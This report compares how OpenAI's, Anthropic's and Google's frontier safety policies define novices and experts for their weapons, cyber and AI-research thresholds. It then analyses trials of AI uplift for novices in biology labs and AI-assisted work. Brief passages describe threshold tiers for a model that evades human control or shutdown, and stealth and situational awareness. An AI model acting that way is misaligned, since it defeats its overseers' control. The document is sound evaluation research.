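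The sports evidence gives a reason to doubt that assumption. Macnamara and colleagues found that practice explains far less of the variance in performance among elite athletes than among athletes in general. Whatever the cause, a factor that helps predict who becomes a competent professional may be almost useless for predicting who becomes the best, because nearly everyone still in contention already has it.

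Someone well above the professional average can still be far from the top. An agriculture researcher with four articles in the leading journals had about twice the average for researchers who published there at all, but at least 460 people had 10 or more. Similarly, an AI model that outperforms a panel of ordinary professionals may be well short of the best people in the field, so if a threshold refers to world-leading specialists, the model needs to be compared directly with them.

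## How company safety policies define novices and experts

Anthropic uses world-leading specialists as the reference point for one of its weapons thresholds and people with undergraduate science degrees for another. OpenAI and Google use other descriptions. Each description implies something about what a person can already do, and therefore what a model would have to add.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025. In May 2026 the company added the *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it complies with laws in California and the European Union, but OpenAI (2026) said the older document remains the foundation of its approach. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) came out in April.

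The table compares the main thresholds. The last column is an interpretation, since the companies don't divide ability this way. Knowledge means facts and methods, practiced skill is what people learn by doing, judgment is deciding what to do when no manual has the answer, and autonomy is doing the work without a person.

| Threshold | Person or group named | Compared with | What the model must supply |
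|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High, biological and chemical | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Tools available in 2021 | Knowledge, and a substitute for some practiced skill |
| OpenAI Critical, biological and chemical | An expert, or nobody | Not stated | Judgment, or full autonomy |
| OpenAI High, cyber | Nobody | Not stated | Practiced skill and autonomy |
| OpenAI Critical, cyber | Nobody | Not stated | Judgment and autonomy |
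| OpenAI High, self-improvement | A mid-career research engineer | OpenAI's researchers in 2024 | Practiced skill and some judgment |
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with, for example, undergraduate STEM degrees | Not stated | Knowledge, and a substitute for some practiced skill |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | One of perhaps hundreds of world-leading specialists | The best AI models of 2023 | Judgment |
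| Anthropic, automated research | All its research scientists and engineers | Their cost, within a factor of five | All four |
| Google critical and tracked levels, weapons | Low to medium resourced actors | No generative AI | Not specified |
| Google critical level, cyber | Nobody | No generative AI | Not specified |
| Google critical level, research automation | Any Google team working on AI capabilities | Roughly the same cost | All four |

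### What a novice is missing

OpenAI's and Anthropic's definitions of a novice overlap but differ. OpenAI requires a relevant technical background, which suggests biology or chemistry. Anthropic's example is any undergraduate STEM degree, which a mathematician could have without working in a laboratory. Students who plan to major in mathematics have unusually high test scores on average, so some of Anthropic's novices may have more aptitude than OpenAI's but less practice.

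Neither company says how much laboratory practice a novice has had. Suppose one biology graduate has spent 50 hours in teaching labs, and another has also worked as a lab assistant, for a total of 2,000 hours. The second has practiced 40 times as much, or just over five doublings. Using the illustrative numbers from the earlier worked example, that is a difference of about 2.4 standard deviations, compared with 1.8 for a large advantage in everything else. Both graduates arguably have a "basic" background, so a company could reach opposite conclusions about the same model depending on which kind of graduate it recruits.

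The companies' thresholds also differ in how much help a model must give. OpenAI's High threshold requires a model to enable novices to create a known threat, while Anthropic's requires it to "significantly help" them create or obtain a weapon and deploy it. A model could help significantly even if most novices still failed. Anthropic's threshold covers groups as well as individuals, and a group needs only one member who is good at the laboratory work.

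Neither threshold sets a time limit. OpenAI's description of the biological and chemical category includes "skill-building", so a model that coached a novice through a year of practice would presumably count. Such coaching deserves serious attention because students in the studies of online learning improved at fairly similar rates when they got good instruction and immediate feedback. A test lasting a few days would measure how much the model's information helps a novice, but it would miss most of what a year of coached practice could add.

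Judging by the examples in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI seems to assume that a novice with good instructions will often fail, and needs something like a mentor to work out what went wrong. The framework has three weapons tiers, and the middle one repeats the High threshold almost word for word. The examples in that tier are information similar to what someone would get by talking to an expert, and help that leads to successful troubleshooting. Step-by-step guidance with specific parameters falls in the tier below.

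That assumption is plausible because diagnosing an unfamiliar problem probably depends more on ability and experience than following a procedure does. But the examples for this tier all concern information, and a novice who gets excellent advice may still lack the manual skill to carry it out. A model could therefore match every example without enabling novices to make anything.

Google describes people by their resources instead of their skill. A model reaches the critical level for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons if it helps "low to medium resourced actors" enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. In April 2026 Google added a lower "tracked" level for the same actors, covering attacks that would cause significant rather than severe harm. A group with little money could consist of experienced chemists or beginners, so this wording doesn't specify their practice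 or aptitude. Any assumptions about these must be in Google's "reference scenarios", which the framework doesn't describe.

One advantage of measuring expected harm is that it avoids the question of how many novices a model must enable. Suppose 500 people would attempt an attack, and a model raises their average chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. The expected number of successful attacks rises from 0.05 to 0.5, whether the model helps everyone a little or a few talented people a lot. But somebody has to estimate how many people would try.

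### The tools used for comparison

OpenAI compares what novices can do with the model to what they could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. Keeping the date fixed means that gains from successive models are counted together. Suppose 2% of novices would succeed with 2021 tools, 8% with last year's model and 10% with a new one. The new model adds 8 percentage points over the 2021 tools but only 2 over last year's model. If a company compared each model only with the previous one, a series of small steps could raise novices' success rate from 2% to 50% without any single release looking dangerous.

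Google compares misuse risk with a world without generative AI, and this fixed baseline has the same advantage. Google uses it to determine whether a model has reached one of these levels. When deciding whether to release a model that has, Google may also consider what other companies' models can already do. If a rival's model is similarly capable and has weak safeguards, Google may conclude that its own release adds little risk.

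Anthropic specifies no baseline for its undergraduate threshold. For its specialist threshold, it suggests comparing against a world where the best AI models available are those from 2023. Those models could already answer many technical questions, so a new model would appear to help slightly less against this baseline than against OpenAI's or Google's.

### Experts and world-leading specialists

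A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or if it completes the whole process itself when connected to laboratory equipment. OpenAI doesn't define "expert". If the expert already has the laboratory skill, the model has to supply something that most experts lack. This resembles the distinction Ericsson and colleagues drew between experts and eminent performers.

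Models that help experts develop known weapons get less attention. The lowest tier in the *Frontier Governance Framework* includes a model that "lowers barriers to experts", the middle tier concerns novices, and the top tier concerns novel threats or full automation. A model that made known weapons much easier for experts to develop, but not for novices, would apparently stay in the lowest tier.

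Anthropic has rewritten its threshold for trained people twice since introducing it in March 2025. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a model would cross the threshold by substantially improving the weapons development of "moderately resourced state programs" that had expert teams, whether by designing novel weapons, speeding up existing work or dramatically lowering technical barriers. The February version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced state programs with threat actors such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" and limited the threshold to weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19.

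Both earlier versions were about expert uplift, but since May 2026 the threshold has been about replacing an expert. A model now crosses it if a well-resourced team could use the model to design and deploy a novel weapon without the world-leading specialist, one of a small number, whom it would otherwise have to recruit. In footnotes, Anthropic gives "hundreds" as an example of a small number and describes such a team as having millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs. In its changelog, Anthropic says only that it made the revision "to better track the threat model of concern".

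The revision makes the threshold harder to reach in one way and easier in another. Under the February wording, a model could cross it by helping a team that already had a specialist work much faster, which no longer seems to count. But the weapon now only has to be capable of harm comparable to COVID-19, whereas before it had to be capable of far more.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi finds it reasonable to treat AI substituting for scarce expertise as the main scenario, but worries about considering only that route. The worry seems justified, because a model that let one specialist do the work of ten could greatly increase the danger without replacing the specialist. The blogger also expects companies to change or find a way around a threshold when a model technically crosses it but seems harmless.

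The new wording also does not specify why the specialists are scarce. If only 300 people can do something because the field is obscure and few have trained in it, a capable recent PhD might learn the work in a few years, and a model that explained the literature well might replace much of that training. But if thousands of people have trained for years and only 300 became good enough, good explanations would probably not be sufficient. A model could therefore replace specialists in an obscure field long before it could replace the same number of specialists in a very competitive one.

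### Researchers as a yardstick

For AI research, the companies mostly compare models with their own staff. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement if its impact is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", relative to what those researchers could do in 2024. "Mid-career" refers to time in the job, which is an unreliable guide to skill. "Highly performant" is more specific about skill, but OpenAI doesn't say how to measure an engineer's performance. The model's impact also depends on how well the researchers use an assistant.

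OpenAI has three tiers for loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model. The tiers compare the model with human experts. A model in the lowest tier does not approach an expert's abilities. A model in the middle tier is broadly equivalent to an expert on complex, sustained tasks, and one in the top tier is better than "the most expert humans" at most complex projects. OpenAI calls most of this scheme exploratory.

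These tiers rank expertise on a single scale, but much human expertise is specific to a field, as the experiments on chess memory showed. One example of the top tier is a model that outperforms the world's leading experts across diverse projects. No one is a leading expert in everything, so the model would have to beat different people in different fields, which is a much higher standard than beating one specialist at one task.

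Anthropic's 2025 policy had a threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of "an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". An entry-level researcher has little practice at the job but probably has above-average ability, since the company presumably hires selectively. The "remote-only" condition limits the comparison to work that someone can do through a computer.

That junior level no longer appears in the policy. A model now crosses the research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress has doubled in speed, or Anthropic expects it to, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that a steady overall rate of progress would not count, even if it would have been dramatically slower without AI.

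Google likewise has one level for a model that can do all the work of any of its AI capabilities teams at about the same cost, and another for when AI progress has substantially accelerated. These thresholds depend on results, so they don't require a view about how researchers acquired their skill, but they are also reached late. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, objected that Anthropic, in its February 2026 argument about this risk, overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

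### Thresholds that name no person

OpenAI defines its Critical threshold for cyberattacks by the tasks a model can do. A model reaches it if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on such targets given only a high-level goal. The High threshold includes automating attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* adds that the model helps "small organizations" but doesn't specify their members' skill. Google's cyber threshold doesn't specify who the model would help, and Anthropic's policy has no separate cyber threshold.

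This wording makes testing simpler, because researchers can run the model against a practice target and see whether it breaks in, without first deciding who counts as an expert. Human skill still affects the result, since a "hardened" system is one that skilled people have tried to protect. Breaking into a badly protected system is much weaker evidence of capability than breaking into one protected by a good security team.

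Biology is harder to test this way because much of the work is physical. Unless a model can operate the laboratory itself, the danger depends on what a person can do with its help. Researchers can't responsibly have novices make a real weapon, so they have to use safer tasks and then argue that success at those tasks would carry over to making one.

### Which models have crossed a threshold

A company may treat a model as having crossed a threshold either because the evidence shows that it has or because the company can't rule it out. OpenAI's most serious public case is of the second kind. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at the High level. The finding about Astra was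 preliminary and drew on expert assessments and a few days of internal tests.

For a Critical model, the *Preparedness Framework* calls for OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. For Astra, OpenAI tightened its security controls and paused only the internal activities that didn't yet meet them. OpenAI therefore seems to have treated a model that might be Critical less strictly than the framework prescribes for one that is.

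In biology, too, companies have often acted because they couldn't rule out a danger. OpenAI acknowledges in the *Frontier Governance Framework* that it has treated models as crossing thresholds without direct evidence that they had. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* cites a 2026 safety report that found several developers had added restrictions because they could not rule out that their models might help novices develop chemical or biological weapons.

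Anthropic's 2025 policy required the company to treat a model as having crossed a threshold if it could not show that the model was far enough below it. According to gentic.news, the company applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in 2025 while uncertain whether the model had reached the threshold. It later concluded more definitely that Claude Mythos 5 met the threshold for non-novel weapons.

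Companies can often rule out a danger with much simpler evidence than they need to confirm it. A model that gives poor troubleshooting advice on a written test probably can't enable novices to make a weapon, but novices who get excellent advice might still fail in the laboratory. OpenAI says that some of its own tests can help rule out a threshold but can't establish that a model has reached it. So when a company treats a model as having crossed a novice threshold, it may mean only that the model now does too well on written tests for them to rule out the danger.

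Google's framework doesn't list which Gemini models have reached which levels, but one of its definitions includes the same precaution. A model reaches the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness if it has enough of both that Google "cannot rule out" the model significantly undermining human control. Google also sets alert thresholds slightly below its critical levels, in case a model reaches a critical level before the next full assessment.

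gentic.news reports that Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 falls short of its specialist threshold, but adopted the protective measures for that threshold anyway. An outside review by MCNAIR describes the same conclusion about the later Mythos 5.1, and notes that the assessment depends on evaluations that take a lot of human work. That work may be unavoidable for now, because a written test is unlikely to capture everything a world-leading specialist contributes to a project. But such evaluations are slow, and few people are qualified to judge the results.

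The evidence about AI research has been even more subjective. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work. The company added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

Anthropic also surveyed its staff as evidence for the risk report it published that month. METR found that the company had counted one missing answer as negative, and recommended a larger sample and more detailed answer options. METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. A larger survey would still rely on employees' impressions of what a model can do, which could be as unreliable as the peer ratings in the life scientists' workshops.

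## Trials that give novices AI help with biology

Trials of novice uplift measure how much a model helps by comparing novices who have one with novices who have only the internet, whereas surveys of employees record opinions about what a model can do for someone. In biology, the trials test the claim that laboratory skill is mostly tacit and so can't be passed on in text.

### The tacit-knowledge argument

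The best-known historical support comes from *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), for which Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley interviewed scientists from the former Soviet and American biological weapons programs. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued that programs with money, materials and written procedures still struggled when they lacked people who had done the work before. Secrecy and bad management also held the programs back, so the history doesn't isolate the effect of tacit knowledge.

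The Nth Country Experiment of the 1960s is the usual counterexample. An American weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a nuclear bomb from public sources, and within about three years they had a credible design. But they only had to design the bomb, not build it, and they had doctorates in physics, so they were much more selected and better trained than the novices in today's thresholds. Although the experiment is good evidence that able people can work out secret knowledge for themselves, it is weak evidence about manual skill.

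In 2025 Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey of RAND, a policy research organization, argued that AI safety assessments relied too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier. In their view, people can put much of this knowledge into words, and models from late 2024 could already do so. They tested this by questioning the models and did not test novices in a laboratory.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, object that people use the term "tacit knowledge" for any know-how an experiment requires. They argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience gives little protection. A review published a month earlier, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), counts limited tacit knowledge as a significant barrier for non-experts. The two papers differ mainly on how quickly a beginner can learn the basic skills,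 which a trial can measure.

### The Active Site trial

The largest such trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025 and was run by Active Site, a research nonprofit. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 people spent up to 156 hours in a laboratory over eight weeks. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. About four-fifths were undergraduates, and a similar share studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics, so the group was closer to the technical novices in the companies' policies than to the general public.

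Half the participants, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The other half could also use the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with the safety filters turned off. Everyone had four hours of training in how to use such models, then worked alone. They received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Staff who didn't know which group a sample came from judged whether it met the standard.

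Three of the five tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus that can't reproduce by itself. Together they formed a "core" sequence that stands in for making a virus from its genetic code. The percentages for single tasks come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary of the trial.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
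|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Keeping cells alive (cell culture) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (cloning) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing the virus | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The last row gives the main measure, which showed no benefit from the models. Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet.

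The clearest sign of a benefit was in cell culture, where 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. The P value was 0.059, so if models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in their favor about 6% of the time. That narrowly misses the usual 5% standard. The test was only for improvement, and one that also allowed for models lowering the success rate would give a P value of roughly 0.1. Models did seem to save time. Half of the model group had succeeded at cell culture by day 31, and half of the internet group by day 45.

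Cell culture is also the worst fit for the strong version of the tacit-knowledge claim. It depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, skills people usually learn from a mentor. More than half of the internet group managed it without a mentor or a model. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, so some of this skill may be hard to put in writing but fairly easy to pick up from a video.

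The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways, because Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants never had to join the tasks into one continuous project. It was harder in others, because participants couldn't ask another person for help, study at home or continue after eight weeks. The success rates therefore don't estimate how many novices could make a weapon.

### What the trial could and couldn't detect

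There were so few successes that two more in the model group would have reversed the main result, putting that group ahead at 7.8%.

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had about a 36% chance (its statistical power) of detecting a real doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. Its power to detect a tripling of the odds, which would raise the rate to about 17%, was still only 73%.

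Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model, which they chose after the trial. They estimated that AI help makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The best guess is therefore a modest benefit, but no benefit is quite possible, and a fivefold benefit is very unlikely. For the core tasks, the estimate is 1.3, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. Given the internet group's success rate of 6.6%, that range implies a rate of about 5% to 16% with AI help.

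The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the model group than of the other group completed the step. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be. Anyone who completes the fourth step of a task has also completed the first three, so a few people who start well can put their group ahead at every later step. The pattern still suggests that models helped people start the tasks and get further, even if few finished.

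*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein, which takes about three days. Three of the five who had OpenAI's o1 model succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If the model made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favor would still occur about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, four people in the model group had succeeded. The paper reports three successes in the internet group, but its counts add up to two. Staff helped anyone who got stuck, which probably made the two groups' results more alike.

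Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that a good test is one that almost nobody can pass without a model, because that leaves plenty of room for improvement. The drawback is that when almost nobody passes in either group, even a trial with 153 people, like Active Site's, is too small to reveal a doubling of the odds of passing. If 30% of the internet group had been able to do the core tasks, a trial of the same size would have detected a doubling about two-thirds of the time.

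They also argue that formal significance tests make little sense for such studies, partly because people vary so much in aptitude and motivation. That seems wrong, because variation between people is the reason to recruit many of them and assign them at random. A trial with five people in each group can't separate the effect of a model from chance differences between the groups. Their advice to record where people fail is sound, though, and it mattered for interpreting the larger trial.

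### The forecasts

Before the Active Site results came out, researchers asked 77 people to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the median forecasts for completing the core tasks in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions.

| Group | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
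| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The typical forecaster expected 27% for the model group, which was clearly too high because the margin of error for that group's result stops at about 13%. The typical forecast for the internet group wasn't clearly wrong, because with 76 people the margin of error runs from about 3% to 14%.

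The virologists made the worst predictions, although there were only 17 of them. They expected 30% of novices to succeed without any AI model. People who have done a task for years may forget how hard it was to learn, which would make experts poor at estimating what novices can do. The result only slightly lowered the median estimate of the chance that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, from 0.3% to 0.2%.

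### Reasoning ability in the laboratory

The Active Site trial also produced some of the most direct evidence on whether aptitude still matters when novices have help from a model. At the end, 127 participants took a nonverbal reasoning test, in which people work out the missing piece of an abstract pattern. Their average score was about 115, higher than about 84% of the general population (mean 100, standard deviation 15).

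Hong and colleagues tested whether these scores predicted success only for cell culture, because the later tasks had too few successes to analyze. In the whole sample, the odds of success were 1.91 times as high for each additional standard deviation in reasoning (margin of error 1.24 to 2.94). If a person with an average score has a 60% chance of success, someone one standard deviation higher would have about a 74% chance, and someone one standard deviation lower about 44%.

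Access to a model multiplied the odds of success on the same task by about 1.8. One standard deviation of reasoning ability was therefore associated with about as large a difference in success as access to the best AI models of mid-2025. The comparison is loose because the researchers assigned the models at random but couldn't assign reasoning ability.

If passing means that a person's underlying skill exceeds some cutoff, an odds ratio of 1.91 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.34 between reasoning and that skill, or 11% of the variance. This fits the earlier evidence on ability, where the revised estimate of the correlation with job performance was 0.31. Participants' scores varied less than the general population's, with a standard deviation of about 12.5, and correcting for this range restriction would raise the correlation to about 0.39.

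Prior biology experience, by contrast, didn't predict success (odds ratio 1.02), probably because of range restriction, since the trial excluded anyone with much experience.

One weakness is that participants took the reasoning test after eight weeks of work, not before. Laboratory practice is unlikely to improve anyone's pattern reasoning much, but people who had done well in the laboratory may have tried harder on the test. The 26 people who didn't take it may also have differed from the rest.

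### Did models replace ability or amplify it?

Reasoning ability should predict success less strongly in the model group if the models replaced people's own reasoning, and more strongly if people who reason well used the models better.

The odds ratio for reasoning was 1.95 in the internet group (P = 0.020) and 1.84 in the model group (P = 0.075). Only the first is statistically significant at the 5% level, but the two estimates are almost the same size, and the one for the model group is less precise. The difference in significance therefore doesn't show that ability stopped mattering when people had models.

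The right test compares the two odds ratios directly, and it gave a P value of 0.90. The trial therefore found no sign that models replaced or amplified reasoning ability, but it was too small to rule out either, which is a common problem when testing for interactions. The model group's odds ratio divided by the internet group's was 0.94, with a margin of error from 0.39 to 2.27. At the low end of that range, reasoning ability would give people with a model no advantage, and at the high end its odds ratio in that group would be above 4.

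Even if a model multiplies everyone's odds of success equally, it helps some people more than others in the sense that matters for a threshold. The next table illustrates this and doesn't report a result. It assumes that 5% of people with average reasoning scores can do a hard task without a model, that a model multiplies everyone's odds of success by 1.8, and that each additional standard deviation in reasoning score multiplies them by 1.91.

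| Reasoning score | Success without a model | Success with a model | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two standard deviations below average | 1.4% | 2.5% | 1.1 |
| Average | 5.0% | 8.7% | 3.7 |
| Two standard deviations above average | 16.1% | 25.7% | 9.6 |

AI help raises the most able novices' chance of success by almost nine times as many percentage points as it does for the least able, even though it multiplies the odds of success by the same factor for both groups. A trial with strong science students could therefore find far more uplift than a trial of the same model with the general public.

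### Novices at a computer

Models helped much more in a study without a laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices eight sets of biology problems to solve at a computer, some with models and some with only the internet. Most sets were difficult written questions, and two involved long programming tasks. People had up to 13 hours for the longest ones.

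With models, novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is about 3.4 times as high. This is a large gain, but the headline result of "4.16× more accurate" overstates it because that figure is an odds ratio. The margin of error for the odds ratio, from 2.63 to 6.87, is well above 1, which would mean no effect.

Novices with models scored higher than those without on seven of the eight sets. Experts working without models also took four of the sets, and the novices with models outscored them on three. On practical virology, for example, the novices with models averaged 28% and the experts 22%. The experts scored higher on molecular biology, by 33% to 25%.

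The novices often seem to have held the models back. On the molecular biology questions, the best model alone scored 49%, nearly twice as much as novices with access to models. Most participants tried to check what the models told them, and those who deferred to the models more tended to do better. The main exception was a general test of very hard questions, on which novices with models scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. But that result is less trustworthy because a few participants had found questions from the test posted online.

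The only set where models didn't help was a long virology design task for which everyone received the key scientific paper. Novices without models scored 58%, compared with 53% for those with them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that providing the paper removed the need to search for it. If so, much of the help models gave on the other sets was in finding information. But the evidence is weak because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions for this task.

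A bigger limitation is that the same ten people answered all six sets of written questions. Each worked both with and without models, which removes differences in ability from the comparison, but ten people are too few to show how much uplift varies among novices. Most were paid staff, and some had experience testing models or writing prompts.

### Why the results differ

Some of the contrast between the two studies arises because they report results on different scales. Active Site's 1.4 is a ratio of success rates, and the comparable number from Zhang and colleagues is about 3.4, not 4.16. The low end of their margin of error is about 2.4 on this scale, just inside the top of the range for the laboratory trial. The true effects probably differ, but by less than the headline figures suggest.

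Participants in both studies used models from the same generation, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so the difference can't be due to one study using newer models.

The most natural explanation is that models supply knowledge, but laboratory work also takes practiced skill. Wrong answers also have worse consequences in a laboratory, where a mistake that would lose one question on a written test can waste days. Even when novices with models were completely confident of an answer, they averaged only about 45% accuracy.

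But the results for individual tasks don't follow that pattern neatly. Models seemed to help most with cell culture, which is hands-on work. They didn't help people finish the cloning task, even though one step, choosing the right pieces of DNA and a way to join them, happens entirely at a computer.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models to find out what went wrong. Of the 77 people in the model group, 60 requested materials for cloning, but only 29 of them had a plan that could have worked. In their last attempt, 27 of the others used the wrong pieces of DNA and four used the wrong method. Of the 29 with a workable plan, 12 (41%) completed the task. The original analysis had counted 56 people as having requested the right materials, which made it look as if most had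 failed at the lab work. Many had in fact requested several pieces of DNA, of which only some were right.

So bad advice caused much of what looked like a lack of hands-on skill. The 41% probably overstates how well the other 31 people would have done with a correct plan, because those who chose correctly despite unreliable advice may have been more able or careful, and so better at lab work too.

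Skill at using models is another difference. Active Site's participants had four hours of training, and 40% of the model group never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of an experiment can help a model identify what went wrong. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, the 2025 models also performed much worse on badly written questions. In a METR note, one of the people who ran the trial suggests that such trials may underestimate how much models can help people who have learned to use them well. That is plausible, but people who used the models more weren't significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, so more use alone doesn't seem to be enough.

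Eight weeks is far longer than 13 hours, but novices in the laboratory got little practice for the time they spent, because cells take days to grow. Those who succeeded at cell culture typically needed three attempts with models and four without. Students in the online courses described earlier could make that many attempts at a skill in minutes, with a correction after each one. A longer trial would probably raise success rates in both groups. It might also widen the gap between them, since people who finish cell culture two weeks sooner have more time for the virus task that depends on it.

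### What newer models might change

The models in both laboratory trials are now more than a year old. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that derailed the cloning task, and they expect future trials to find more uplift. The forecasters were more cautious, predicting after they saw the 2025 results that 7% of novices with models would complete the core tasks if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% if it did so in 2030.

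The recount of the notebooks suggests that 7% may be too low. Suppose the 31 people with unworkable plans had received correct advice and then succeeded at the same 41% rate as the others. About 13 more people would have completed the cloning task, raising the model group's success rate from 16% to 32%, compared with 18% for the internet group. A third of those who actually completed it also completed the other two core tasks. If the same held for the additional 13, the share completing all three would have risen from 5% to about 11%.

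That estimate is generous about those 31 people's bench skills, but it corrects only one kind of mistake, and newer models may also help more with the other tasks. Under that estimate, about 89% of novices would still have failed, most of them at hands-on work.

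## Trials of AI help at work and who gains most

The laboratory trials recruited only novices, so they can't show whether a model helps beginners more than experienced people. Economists have studied this in ordinary jobs, usually by asking whether AI narrows the gap between weak and strong performers. But a weak performer may be new to the job or less able. The difference matters for thresholds because a model that replaces experience could soon let a talented novice do professional work, while one that replaces ability could let more people learn the work, though they would still need the training.

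### A call center that separated the two

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer support agents, mostly in the Philippines, who answered technical questions from American small businesses by chat. Some got an assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested replies. It helped them resolve 15% more problems per hour on average.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranked the agents by their earlier speed, success rate and customer ratings, and controlled for time at the firm. The least skilled fifth resolved 36% more problems per hour with the assistant, while the most skilled fifth showed no significant change. When the researchers instead compared agents by experience and controlled for skill, those in their first month resolved 0.7 more problems per hour with the assistant, and those with more than a year at the firm gained nothing.

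The assistant therefore seems to have replaced some experience and also some skill that time at the firm doesn't explain. That skill isn't quite the same as aptitude, because an agent who does better than colleagues hired in the same month may learn faster, have worked at another call center, or try harder. The firm also introduced the assistant gradually rather than assigning it at random, although a small randomized pilot gave similar results.

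The assistant probably helped by passing on the best agents' methods. Its developers trained it on past chats and gave extra weight to those of top performers, who tend to ask more questions before they propose a solution. The best agents already worked this way, so they had little to gain. Their success rates and customer ratings fell slightly.

Some of the benefit came from learning. When the AI system crashed, agents who had used it for a few months still finished chats faster than before they got it, but only if they had been following its suggestions closely. These estimates are noisy because crashes were rare.

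Call-center agents all started at about 1.8 resolved problems per hour. Those who had the assistant from the start reached 2.5 after two months, while the others took eight to ten months. This suggests that people learn the job fairly quickly and that most of a year's experience adds about 40% to their output, so saving someone several months of it is very different from replacing years of laboratory practice.

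Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, found a similar pattern in a randomized experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. Support agents with low customer ratings gained the most from an AI assistant. The top fifth got worse ratings with the assistant, and more of their customers came back with the same problem within three days. Agents handle several chats at once, and top performers who used the assistant spent longer away from each one. Ni and colleagues grouped agents by past ratings, so the low performers may have been inexperienced, less able or both.

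### When everyone submits the same answer

A gap can also narrow because everyone hands in much the same work. In early 2023, Noy and Zhang gave 453 experienced professionals two short writing tasks, such as press releases, and let half of them use ChatGPT for the second (*Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*). That half finished about 40% faster, and graders rated their work 18% higher. The correlation between people's grades on the two tasks was 0.41 in the group without ChatGPT and 0.14 in the group with it, so with ChatGPT the first grade explained about 2% of the variance in the second instead of 17%.

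Most participants pasted in ChatGPT's text with little or no editing, so their own skill barely mattered. Their grades were no higher on average than those of raw ChatGPT output. The study also cannot separate inexperience from low ability, because it measured people's starting level with a single graded task.

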